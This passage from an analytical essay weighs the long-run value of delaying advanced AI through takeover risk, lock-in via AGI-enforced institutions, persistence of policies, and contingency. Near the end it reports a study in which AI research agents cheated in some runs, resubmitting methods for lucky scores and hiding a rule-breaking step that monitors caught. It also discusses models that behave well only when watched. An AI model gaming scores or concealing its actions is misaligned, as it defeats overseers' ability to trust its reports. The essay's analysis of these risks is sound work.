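Barnett thinks there are considerations on both sides, so preventing an AI takeover is plausibly about neutral for a total utilitarian. But s can be nonzero even if we don't know which future is better. Suppose the human-run future is worth 1 and the AI-run future is equally likely to be worth 0, 1 or 1.5. The gaps are 1, 0 and −0.5, which average about 0.17, so preventing a takeover still has some long-run value. If the AI-run future instead has a 90% chance of being worth 0 and a 10% chance of being worth 10, the average gap is exactly zero, even though a takeover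 would probably be a disaster. The average can depend heavily on unlikely but extreme possibilities, which are also the hardest to estimate.

### Other species and aliens

Charlie Guthmann pointed out in a comment on Barnett's post that even an asteroid that wiped out humanity might not leave the universe empty, because aliens might exist. MacAskill gives rough probabilities in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually develop intelligence and rebuild civilisation, since the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If no species did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe.

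If both chances are exactly 50%, there is a 25% chance that nobody ever takes our place. If these replacements would also be as good as a human civilisation on average, preventing human extinction is worth 75% less than it would be if extinction were certain to leave nobody in our place, so s = 0.25. MacAskill gives the 75% figure as an example.

This is an illustration rather than an estimate, and it could easily be too low. MacAskill notes that whatever destroyed intelligent life on Earth would probably also threaten the planet's habitability. The reduction also applies only if humans would otherwise have occupied the later species' place for a very long time. In the standard example, civilisation ends after a million years anyway, so a species that needed a hundred million years to evolve could do so whether or not humans died out early. Early extinction would therefore still lose the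 full 100 million units.

The figure of 0.25 also does not apply to an AI takeover. MacAskill points out that an AI civilisation would plausibly keep aliens out of our part of the universe, so the value of that future depends on how good the AI civilisation would be. He suspects that most readers will expect it to be worse than a human one, but he sees no strong reason to hold a view on that, or on whether a future dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China.

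### Futures under human control

A delay could matter even with no risk of a takeover if human-run futures also differ greatly in value. For example, the extra time might let lawmakers agree on protections for digital minds before companies create billions of them. Humans would be in charge with or without the delay, but the two futures could be very different for most of the beings in them.

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such differences are probably enormous. On their scale, extinction is worth 0 and a "best feasible future", one about as good as the top 0.01% of ways things could go, is worth 1. They set the values in between by comparing gambles, so a future is worth 0.6 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 60% chance of a best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction. They call a future worth at least 0.9 a "eutopia" and one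 worth more than 0.5 "mostly great".

They then describe a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. It sounds close to ideal, but there are many ways it could still miss most of what was possible:

- It might be far too small. If value grows in proportion to resources, a society that filled only our own galaxy could achieve just a 20-billionth of what was possible.
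- People might misunderstand wellbeing, and fill the world with blissful minds that lack friendship and knowledge when those things matter too.
- They might give digital beings too few rights, or give them so many votes that human values disappear.
- The first groups to reach other stars might keep them permanently and use them badly.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think a single serious mistake could lose most of a future's value, because that value may be the product of many factors rather than their sum. In a simple version of their model, five independent factors each take a random value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. A future better than 75% of the others scores only 0.034, while one in a thousand scores about 0.48 or more. The average future is worth about 93% less than one that scores 0.48.

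The size of this gap depends on the assumptions. If a society that gets one thing right tends to get the others right too, good futures are much more common. In the extreme case where all five factors always equal one another, the average product is one-sixth, more than five times as high. The number of factors is also a guess, and *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of them the average future would be worth almost nothing compared with the best. The same post objects that the model leaves out futures worse than extinction, because no factor can fall below zero. Including them would widen the gap.

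The gap also depends on one's moral theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a theory "fussy" if very few futures come close to the best, and "easygoing" if many do. Total utilitarianism is fussy because a future comes close to the best only if it uses nearly all the available resources in nearly the best way. In one illustrative comparison, where the best feasible future is worth 1, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on a theory of this kind and 0.8 on a theory with an upper limit to how good the future can be. The gap for the same society is therefore 0.9999 on the first theory and 0.2 on the second.

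An upper limit on value doesn't always make a theory easygoing. If the limit applies to good and bad things separately, a vast civilisation could miss out on a mostly great future by using even one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things. The theories that avoid this subtract the bad from the good before applying a low upper limit, but they have odd results. On such a theory, a future with a million galaxies of suffering, just balanced by happiness elsewhere, could become mostly great if one utopia were added around a single star.

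Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing theories are probably wrong, but they admit that fussy theories aren't intuitive either. Fussy theories imply that we should hope for a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction over a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. They add that hoping for an outcome is different from being entitled to gamble on it. Some readers will take this implication as a reason to doubt fussy theories. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse also warns against calling a future barren because it has only a tiny fraction of the best possible value. It could still be far better than the world today.

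People can hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a working aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. How far a typical human-run future falls short therefore depends partly on how many people try to make it good.

### Which good future to measure from

The gap is a fraction of the good future's value, so its importance depends on how valuable that future is. MacAskill gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and the future is worth 10% of the best feasible one if it does. Removing all risk to survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Leaving the risk unchanged but making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

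If the best feasible future is worth 100 units a year, the typical future in which humanity survives is worth 10. Suppose an AI takeover would leave nothing of value. It would then lose all the value of the typical human-run future, so s = 1, but that is only 10 units a year. The typical human-run future falls 90 units a year short of the best one, a much larger loss even though s is slightly lower, at 0.9.

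A delay could still do at least as much good by preventing a takeover as by improving human-run futures. MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his view is that improving an already good future may be much harder than avoiding a catastrophe, so he puts the two only "in the same ballpark" of priority.

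## Persistence: whether the arrival of advanced AI fixes the long-run future

A gap of 100 units a year between two futures matters much less if it closes after a few decades. Suppose a delay to AI gives lawmakers time to write better rules for digital minds. A later government might repeal those rules, or a later government in the world without the delay might adopt the same ones. In both cases the two futures end up alike, so the delay has no lasting effect.

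In the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes the worry that the effects of our actions "wash out". People who raise it often make an exception for extinction, since an extinct species doesn't recover. But that exception doesn't cover an AI takeover that leaves a growing civilisation behind. If nobody can predictably influence how good a civilisation will be in the distant future, then preventing such a takeover helps the people it would kill or disempower but has no predictable long-run benefit. The objection, if correct, would therefore remove most of the potential long-run benefit of delaying AI.

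### The chance per year that something cancels the difference

Doubts about predicting the far future go back at least to 1903, when the philosopher G. E. Moore wrote that nobody who thinks rationally about effects would rely on "any forecast that went beyond a few centuries at most". Tarsney quotes this passage in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* and adds more recent reasons for doubt. Political and economic experts often predict little better than chance, and their accuracy falls as they look further ahead. In complex systems, small initial differences can also produce huge ones later. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nobody has a good collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead.

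Tarsney then asks how much fading it would take to defeat the case for acting on the far future. Suppose an action raises the probability of a better state of the world by p, and that state is worth v(t) more per year than the alternative. Each year there is also a chance r that some event cancels the difference. The expected value of the action is then

p × ∫₀^τ v(t) × e^(−rt) dt.

The term e^(−rt) is the probability that nothing has cancelled the difference by time t. It has the same effect as a discount rate, but it comes from uncertainty rather than from caring less about later people.

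A cancelling event can end either the better state or the worse one. If the better state is "civilisation exists", a later catastrophe could end civilisation anyway, or another species could evolve and build a civilisation after humans had died out. A difference therefore lasts only if both states would endure. In MacAskill's framework, the average wait for a cancelling event, 1/r, is persistence multiplied by contingency, because it measures the extra time in the better state that the action brings about.

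To see how much depends on r, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Spent on public health in poor countries, it would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spent on reducing existential risk, it is assumed to raise the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years by two in a hundred trillion. Tarsney deliberately makes this effect tiny, supposing that all of humanity's work for a thousand years would raise the probability by only one percentage point and that $1 million buys two trillionths of that work. Only value more than a thousand years away counts in favour of the second option. In the table, a result above 1 means that reducing existential risk does more good than public health.

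| Chance of a cancelling event per year | Average wait | Result if civilisation settles other stars | Result if it stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 47 million | 0.012 |

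If civilisation spreads to other stars, reducing existential risk is worth more when r is below about 0.000135 a year. If it stays on Earth, r has to be below about 0.000000012, which would mean an average wait of over 80 million years. The first column of results grows so steeply because a civilisation spreading in every direction reaches far more stars over time, so a difference that lasts longer also affects a much larger civilisation.

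These thresholds are for one grant with a tiny effect, and a government that delayed AI by a year could plausibly change the odds by vastly more. Even for the grant, the Earth-bound threshold would rise to about 0.006 a year if p were one in ten billion and life in the solar system were worth 100 times as much as today. But the sensitivity to r also applies to AI. Tarsney suspects that r is higher for reforms of values and institutions than for extinction, because people can undo a reform, or achieve it later if they fail the first time.

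### A half-life of a century

The half-life of a difference is the time after which it has a 50% chance of having disappeared. If the chance of disappearing is the same every year, then

r = ln 2 / half-life, and expected duration = 1 / r = half-life / ln 2.

For a half-life of 100 years, r is about 0.0069 a year and the expected duration is about 144 years. The expected duration is longer than the half-life because a few differences last many centuries and raise the average. A permanent difference lasts the full 1,000,000 years of the standard example.

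Now suppose that an action raises the probability of the better future by one percentage point, and that the better future is worth 100 units a year more for as long as the difference lasts. The action is worth 1% × 100 × the expected duration, so its value in units happens to equal the duration in years:

| Half-life of the difference | Expected duration | Value of one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
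| 50 years | 72 years | 72 units |
| 100 years | 144 years | 144 units |
| 10,000 years | 14,400 years | 14,400 units |
| 1 million years | 721,000 years | 721,000 units |
| Permanent | 1 million years | 1 million units |

(The fourth row accounts for civilisation ending after a million years.) With a half-life of a century, a percentage point is worth only slightly more than the 99 units lost when the same future arrives a year late. If the difference is permanent, a percentage point is worth about 10,000 times that loss. Disagreement about persistence can therefore change the value of a percentage point by a factor of about 7,000, which is larger than most people's disagreements about how good the futures would be.

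### Laws that voters almost rejected

Historical evidence on how long the effects of human choices last is scarce, partly because it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise. A popular law may survive for a century, but voters would probably have passed it eventually even if it had failed at first.

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff got around this by studying close votes. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), describes a record of more than 800 state policies on which Americans voted in close referendums since 1900. Freitas-Groff gives more detail in a forum post, *How long do policy changes matter*. Every vote fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. When a vote is that close, luck largely decides it, so policies that barely passed should otherwise resemble policies that barely failed. Any later difference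 between the two groups is then probably due to the vote itself. (Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.)

A century later, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, against just under 40% of those that barely failed. The gap had shrunk from 100 percentage points to about 40. The votes came to matter less mostly because the same change would have come anyway. About 40 of the 60 lost points came from rejected policies that lawmakers or voters adopted later, and only about 20 came from successful policies that were no longer in force.

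Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of a policy's effect at about 50 years. If that half-life were constant, the gap between places that passed a policy and places that didn't, measured by the share with the policy in force, would shrink from 100 percentage points to 25 after a century. But most of the catching up happens in the first few decades, and the gap then closes much more slowly, so Freitas-Groff thinks that passing a policy probably keeps it in force for at least 100 extra years on average. Organisations in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good, had typically assumed about five extra years when estimating the value of policy work.

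The explanation that best fits the data is that people stop paying attention. A policy reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest then returns to normal whichever side wins. Freitas-Groff found no sign that having a policy in place builds support for it over time. Policies that might cost or save a lot of money lasted about as long as others, but those that affected more people or got more news coverage before the election didn't last as long.

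This is strong evidence against the idea that political choices generally stop mattering within a few years, but it doesn't transfer easily to AI. A century is one ten-thousandth of the standard future, and a gap that halved every 500 years from then on would be negligible long before the end. A law can also remain in force after it has stopped having much effect. *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, a theoretical study of legislatures, starts from the observation that new technology and changing populations make old policies fit the world less well. All these votes also took place in American states whose basic institutions hardly changed. Freitas-Groff notes that anyone who expects AI to "upend everything" may need to count a policy's effect only until it does.

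If state laws last because people stop paying attention to them, rules about advanced AI may last less well than the average state law, since they are unlikely to be forgotten. And if AI assistants could easily review every old statute and organise campaigns against the bad ones, neglect would protect fewer laws than it does today, so persistence after advanced AI would need another cause.

### What it means for a feature to lock in

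MacAskill accepts that history has changed constantly but denies that we can infer much from this about the distant future. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always comes to rest in one slot. Societies might similarly change a great deal for a while and then settle.

The usual word for settling is lock-in. MacAskill takes his preferred definition from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world locks in at some time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer outcomes remain likely. In "global value lock-in", powerful actors might have ended up with many different values beforehand. Afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that anyone powerful will ever adopt others.

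Under this definition, the future can be locked in even if everything keeps changing. Suppose either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after building superintelligence. Its system of government might change beyond recognition over the following centuries, but where those changes led could still depend on which country had won. A ruler who could change course at any time, but reliably never wants to, also locks in the future, just as effectively as one who can't.

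There is no sharp boundary between lock-in and ordinary path dependence, since "notable" and "much less" are matters of degree. This matters little for valuing a delay, because we need the expected duration of the difference. A feature that is 60% locked in can be valued accordingly.

### How AI could stop values from changing

People have long tried to fix the long-run future, and have mostly failed because they die, their children disagree with them, and the institutions they leave behind drift from their original purposes. Advanced AI could remove each of these obstacles.

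Institutions are the clearest case, and the one that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman work out in most detail. As MacAskill summarises their argument, a dominant government could do the following:

1. Write a constitution, which can be as complicated as it likes, and train an AGI to understand it and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give that AGI the power to enforce it, for example by making every police and military robot obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes.
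3. Store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, in many places.
4. Restart the original AGI from time to time to check that later versions, which have gone on learning, still have the original goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret it. Two rival countries could also bind each other by treaty in this way if each could verify that the other's military systems were loyal to the treaty.

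The storage step is the least doubtful. Suppose a government keeps ten copies, each with a 1% chance of destruction every year, and replaces lost copies at the end of the year. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁴ over a million years. This assumes that the losses are independent, but a world war or a single order to delete everything could destroy all the copies at once. Deliberate attack and a change of mind are therefore much greater threats to such an institution than physical decay.

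Rulers could also stay in power by not dying. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. If medicine also stopped ageing, even a purely selfish leader would have a reason to plan for the next thousand years.

Values could outlive their holders too. Most future beings will probably be AI systems, and whoever designs them can choose what they want. A dictator could design citizens who sincerely approve of the regime, and would then not need surveillance or secret police. Designing citizens could also entrench values in a democracy. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works similarly, parents and companies who design the next generation to share their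 morals might stop it without intending any harm.

People might also change themselves. A religious believer could choose to become incapable of doubt, or a party loyalist could make that loyalty irrevocable, and friends might pressure others to do the same. Some changes would remove any motive to reverse them, as when a person acquires both the desire to obey a teacher and the desire to keep that desire.

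### Fewer shocks from outside

An invention, a drought or an army can bring down even a regime whose goals never change. MacAskill thinks advanced AI would make all of these threats less likely.

New technologies have often overturned the existing order, but there may be a limit to what can be discovered. Once a civilisation has discovered nearly everything, a state MacAskill calls technological maturity, it faces no more surprises from new technology. Better prediction would also help rulers avoid mistakes and prepare for natural disasters.

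Competition would end if one group gained power over the whole world. An intelligence explosion makes this more likely because growth would be so fast that a small lead could soon become decisive. MacAskill doesn't think a global dictatorship would completely fix the long-run future, since the dictator might give up power or reflect seriously on how to use it. But a dictator would never have to hear an opposing argument, and people who seize absolute power are unusually likely to be sadistic or narcissistic.

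Even without a single winner, power could stop changing hands if defence became much easier than attack. Star systems might be easy to defend, because an invader would have to cross an enormous distance to reach a prepared defender. Whoever claimed a star first could then keep it. If stars belonged to whoever reached them first, the groups that were strongest when settlement began would own almost everything from then on. If governments auctioned the stars, the richest groups would. Owners could still trade, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the initial one.

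MacAskill thinks space settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion. Minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy we can reach. Capturing that much of the Sun's output would itself be a gigantic project.

### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

Lock-in can start before any of these technologies exists. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can at first secure their power for only ten years. They use those ten years to secure the next twenty, those twenty to secure the next forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, the outcome could become irreversible well before anyone can build an institution that lasts forever.

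Whether this works depends on how quickly the leaders' position improves. If each period is twice as long as the last, they need 17 periods to cover a million years. With a 10% chance of losing power in every period, they have only about a 17% chance of getting that far. But if the chance of losing power also halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, they have about an 81% chance. So each period has to be safer than the last as well as longer. In Tarsney's model, this means the chance per year of a cancelling event has to fall very fast.

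MacAskill suggests that the process might already have started with the American founders. The values in their Constitution have survived for about 250 years and gained influence. If the United States led the world into the age of superintelligence and built AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders would have shaped the very long-term future. But nobody in 1787 could have predicted this with any confidence, and a decision about delaying AI requires that kind of prediction.

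### A third of the uncertainty

MacAskill estimates that the events of this century will, in expectation, resolve about a third of today's uncertainty about the value of the long-run future. He measures this uncertainty by variance, which describes how widely the possible values are spread.

Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100 units a year, with even odds today. The variance falls by a third if events this century move the odds to about 79 to 21 in either direction. It also falls by a third, on average, if this century has a one-in-three chance of settling the outcome completely and otherwise settles nothing. The estimate is compatible with both cases and with many in between.

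He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. On this view, the long-run future depends more on which humans end up in charge, and with what institutions, than on whether humans end up in charge.

The figure is a personal judgement, not derived from a model, but he gives some of his reasoning. When he wrote in August 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, his own summary of the argument, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at more than one in three. He also points out how often the powerful have tried to entrench themselves. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had vanished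 from Europe by 1350.

These examples show that people will try to lock in their values once they can. They are poor evidence that people will succeed, because other regimes on his list, such as those of Hitler and Pol Pot, lasted only a few years. His case for permanence therefore depends almost entirely on what the new technologies can do.

### What could still undo it

In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this could be the most important century in history, named lock-in as one of the weakest points in the argument and called his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied much of the missing detail, but several difficulties remain.

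One is competition. A reader of Forethought's summary asked what would happen if there were many immortal rulers or AI-run institutions with conflicting values. They might fight and evolve under natural selection much as living things do, and some might want to create successors unlike themselves. The usual answers are that one group will win early or that strong defences will keep the peace, but neither seems assured. If selection did continue, the long-run future might even be quite predictable, since the values best suited to expansion would win regardless of the starting point. A better start to the AI era would then make no lasting difference, which is the fading objection.

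Distance creates another difficulty. By Tarsney's figures, the far side of the Milky Way is about 130,000 light years away. A settlement there that asked Earth for instructions would wait 260,000 years for a reply, more than a quarter of the standard future. No central authority could supervise a settlement with that delay, so each settlement would need its own copy of whatever enforced the original values. MacAskill imagines spacecraft that carry an AGI and build telescopes to listen for further orders, but the AGI would have to decide for itself whether to obey.

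Still, distance would probably weaken lock-in rather than end it. Suppose each settlement has a 1% chance of abandoning the original values every 10,000 years. After a million years, about 37% would still hold them, and much of the original difference would remain. The outcome is much worse for the founders if settlements that abandon those values also spread faster or can conquer their neighbours. This objection is therefore strongest when combined with competition.

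It may also be very hard to hold any goal constant. Copying preserves a model's weights exactly, but somebody still has to apply the goal to situations its authors never imagined. For example, anyone applying a constitution that gives every person one vote would have to decide how to count digital people who can merge or make a million copies of themselves. If asked to decide, the original AGI might give an answer its designers would have hated. It would also have to judge successors far more capable than itself, and they might be able to deceive it.

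This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to preserve *particular* values, but less of a problem for the claim that something will lock in. An AGI that misunderstands its constitution in the same way every time it restarts still fixes the future, though not in the way its makers intended. And if developers can't give AI systems the goals they want at all, the systems' own goals might persist instead. But the result becomes harder to predict. If we can't say whether the future would be better with a delay or without one, the difference between the two adds nothing to the delay's expected value, even if it lasts for a million years.

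People could also choose not to make their institutions permanent. Governments might agree that constitutions must expire, or keep the power to switch off any system that enforces one. MacAskill worries that those in power will see this as reckless, because a democracy that leaves the future open might one day lose control of it to fascists. But he describes some AI-enforced treaties that aren't indefinite as probably desirable, and an agreement with an end date would give people many of the benefits of a permanent one.

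These objections together seem strong enough to make permanence far from certain. They would have to be much stronger to make it irrelevant. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the difference a delay makes has a half-life of 100 years, and a 1% chance that it is permanent. The expected duration is

0.99 × 144 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,100 years,

and nearly all of it comes from the 1%. Even a chance of permanence of one in 7,000 would double the expected duration. Tarsney makes the same point about r: when we are unsure how fast differences fade, the slowest plausible rate dominates the calculation for the distant future.

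Tarsney is uneasy about relying on this when the probabilities are minuscule, since the case for the $1 million grant could depend on a chance of one in 10¹⁸ or less. Someone can reasonably refuse to base a decision on such a remote possibility. A 1% chance of lock-in is much larger, and people routinely take precautions against less likely events. But the 1% has to be the chance that the particular feature a delay would change becomes permanent. A high chance that *something* will lock in this century isn't enough, because the delay might not affect it.

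## Contingency: whether a delay changes which future arrives, and in which direction

Suppose advanced AI fixes the values that guide civilisation for the next million years. If it would fix the same values with or without a one-year delay, the delay's only long-run effect is the timing loss. The delay has a further effect only if it changes how likely different futures are, and that change could be good or bad. If one future is better than another by 100 units a year for the whole million years, shifting one percentage point of probability from the worse future to the better one gains about 1 million units, and the opposite shift loses the same amount.

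### A later date for the same transition

Barnett argues that defenders of delay must show that it is "durably setting us on a better trajectory", not just postponing an inevitable transition to a world run by AI. Barnett considers this an extraordinarily strong claim. Experts with plenty of data still disagree about the effects of a housing policy over the next twenty or thirty years, so Barnett sees little hope of predicting the effects of a delay to AI over billions of years.

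Some past transitions look inevitable, and farming is Ord's clearest example. Scholars disagree, though, about whether the Industrial Revolution would ever have happened if it hadn't started the way it did. The phonetic alphabet arose only once.

Advanced AI looks more like farming, which arose independently in several places, than like the alphabet, which was probably invented only once. But farming took different forms, with wheat in the Near East and maize in Mexico, and a delay could still affect the form that AI takes.

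We can express this as contingency. Let q be the chance of a good future without the delay, and q + Δ the chance with it. If the good future lasts equally long whenever it happens, the delay's contingency is

Δ / (q + Δ).

If the delay raises the chance from 60% to 61%, contingency is 1/61, or about 1.6%. If it only postpones the same transition, Δ and contingency are both zero. If it lowers the chance, contingency is negative.

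Barnett asks for an effect that is both permanent and predictable, which is more than the calculation requires. A seat-belt law is worth passing because it improves the odds, even though nobody can predict which drivers it will save. But the calculation does require some reason to think that Δ is positive rather than negative, and Barnett can fairly ask for one.

Charlie Guthmann, commenting on Barnett's post, suggests that some prediction may still be possible. Someone who learned five million years ago that humans would evolve couldn't have foreseen much about chimpanzees' future, but might have guessed that humans would come to dominate and that there would be fewer chimpanzees. This example supports rough predictions about what happens when a more capable species or system appears, but it is much less useful for predicting what would change if that species or system appeared a year later.

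### Whether different starting points lead to the same values

A delay might change who controls advanced AI without changing the long-run future, because different groups might come to hold the same moral values if they think for long enough. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a surprising number of their early readers expected even a global dictator to work out what is valuable and then pursue it.

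Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this. People today agree about the value of health, wealth and freedom partly because these are useful for almost any goal. That agreement could break down if technology lets people pursue exactly what they want. Someone who values only pleasure might fill the world with minds in featureless bliss, which someone who values satisfied preferences would see as a terrible waste. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

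Past moral progress doesn't reassure them much either. The spread of liberal values might have depended on which countries industrialised first or won the major wars. It might also reflect an economy that needs educated workers, which could change once human labour has no economic value.

Their main argument doesn't depend on whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, most people may find those truths so alien that they refuse to act on them or prefer not to learn them. If there aren't, people who start with different intuitions have no obvious reason to reach the same moral views. Even two people who want to maximise pleasure could disagree about which experiences are most pleasant, and so want to build very different worlds.

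Groups that never agree might still trade. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, most people want a comfortable utopia and a minority wants as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies we can reach, both get nearly everything they want. With such a deal, it matters less which group starts out strongest, as long as each keeps enough power to bargain. The most important effect of a delay would then be on whether one group takes everything.

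Suppose a delay makes it one percentage point more likely that a coalition of democracies, rather than a single ruler, controls advanced AI, and there is a 40% chance that both would eventually lead to equally good futures. The delay's lasting effect is then equivalent to a shift of 0.6 percentage points. The chance of convergence reduces the value of the shift, but convergence would have to be almost certain to eliminate that value. Convergence also can't reverse extinction, and Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that an early lock-in could prevent convergence.

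### What a year of safety research buys

A delay could improve the odds most directly by giving researchers more time to make AI systems safe. How much a year of delay helps depends on when it comes. At the rates Bostrom assumes in his timing models, a year of delay before AGI exists lowers a 20% risk by about 1 percentage point, while the first few months of work on a finished system lower it by more than 6 points.

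Those rates are guesses, but there is now some evidence that safety research goes faster with more capable AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems to fix in small open models, including deception, invented facts and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on a single chip, checked the score and started again.

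The agents' best methods reduced all ten problems. The improvements also appeared on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each devising methods. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the problems, and the best agent method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve the results.

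An hour of an agent's work cost about $4, compared with $150 for a researcher. A budget of $1 million would buy about 250,000 agent hours or 6,700 human hours, not counting the cost of the chips used for training. If such agents can do much of the work, a year's delay before they existed would have produced far less safety research than a year's delay now. A year with better agents might produce even more. This favours a later delay, and a shorter one if agents can finish the work in weeks.

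However, Chen and colleagues chose problems that existing tests can measure. The human researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents' winning methods were the best of roughly 150 attempts, which somewhat inflates the agents' scores. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by luck, and some hid a step that broke the rules.

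Many of the hardest questions have no test to optimise. For example, researchers may have to judge whether a model behaves well because it has good goals or because it detects that it is being watched. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how automated research on such questions could fail even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. The agents could produce a convincing case that the next system is safe, with an error that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. Developers would then launch the system with false confidence.

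For example, suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20%, with 10 points from problems that tests can measure and 10 from problems that are hard to measure. Agents remove 8 of the measurable points before launch with or without a delay, which leaves a risk of 12%. With an extra year, they remove 1 more point, and researchers lower the hard-to-measure risk by 5%, or half a point. The total falls to 10.5%. Most of the remaining risk comes from hard-to-measure problems, which a year does little to reduce.

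*Wei Dai's Shortform* suggests that people may be unable to deal with some dangers other than AI takeover without a pause of several decades. Protecting the welfare of AI systems may require an understanding of consciousness, and defending people against AI persuasion may require progress in philosophy that nobody knows how to speed up. If this is right, the benefit of a delay doesn't rise steadily with its length. An extra year of work on a problem that takes thirty years to solve may achieve almost nothing if AI arrives before the work is finished.

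### Learning by using the technology

Barnett expects even a long delay to do little for safety. Barnett argues that aeroplanes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because millions of people used them, which exposed faults that engineers could fix, and that halting development mostly interrupts this process. Barnett thinks AI follows the same pattern, since language models have become better at doing what users want and at staying within safety rules.

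This is a good argument against keeping useful systems off the market until somebody has a complete theory of safety. It is a weaker argument against a pause in training, because people can keep using existing models during the pause and learning from their faults. One of Barnett's readers also pointed out that people find it harder to adapt to a technology that changes very quickly. If developers replace a model every few weeks, people have little time to find its faults.

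Learning from a technology in use has sometimes meant pausing its use. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft for well over a year while Boeing fixed the fault. Society couldn't respond this way to a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to investigate it. Barnett's examples are therefore most relevant if dangerous AI systems cause smaller accidents first, which they may well do.

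Barnett also saw no evidence in January 2026 that the good behaviour of AI models was an elaborate deception. Later events make this slightly less reassuring. The agents that concealed rule-breaking steps from Chen and colleagues did so only to get a better score, and the monitors caught them. This is much less serious than a plan to deceive humanity, but it shows that capable models sometimes hide what they are doing.

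Some defenders of a pause reply that five well-timed years could halve the risk by greatly increasing the total amount of safety work. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by the same proportion each year, halving it in five years means a reduction of about 2.6 percentage points in the first year. Barnett would put the figure close to zero. No experiment can settle this, because nobody has measured the risk. The evidence on automated research gives some reason to reject a figure of zero for a pause that leaves researchers with strong models, but it can't show that the figure is near 2.6.

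### More time for institutions

A delay could also help if governments used it to prepare, but lawmakers who doubt that advanced AI is coming could easily spend an extra year on other things. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill favours slowing the intelligence explosion itself, when decision-makers would have evidence of advanced AI and would face many important choices in a short time.

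He sees two main obstacles. If the United States slows down, China could go faster and perhaps overtake it before anyone noticed. Laws would also be hard to enforce, because much of the progress could come from better software, which is far easier to hide than a new power station.

But he thinks the leaders of both countries would probably prefer a slower explosion, because an economy that doubled every six months would threaten anyone already in power. Spies would also make it hard to hide a sudden acceleration for long, so each country could respond if the other broke an agreement. That would make cooperation easier than if they had only one chance to cheat.

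MacAskill suggests several ways to slow down:

- Governments could require safety tests for any AI system that does AI research.
- Developers could keep humans involved in research decisions.
- A leading country could avoid pooling its companies' computing power, which would suddenly give the largest training runs about three times as much.
- Countries could agree to build only a certain number of chips or power stations a year.

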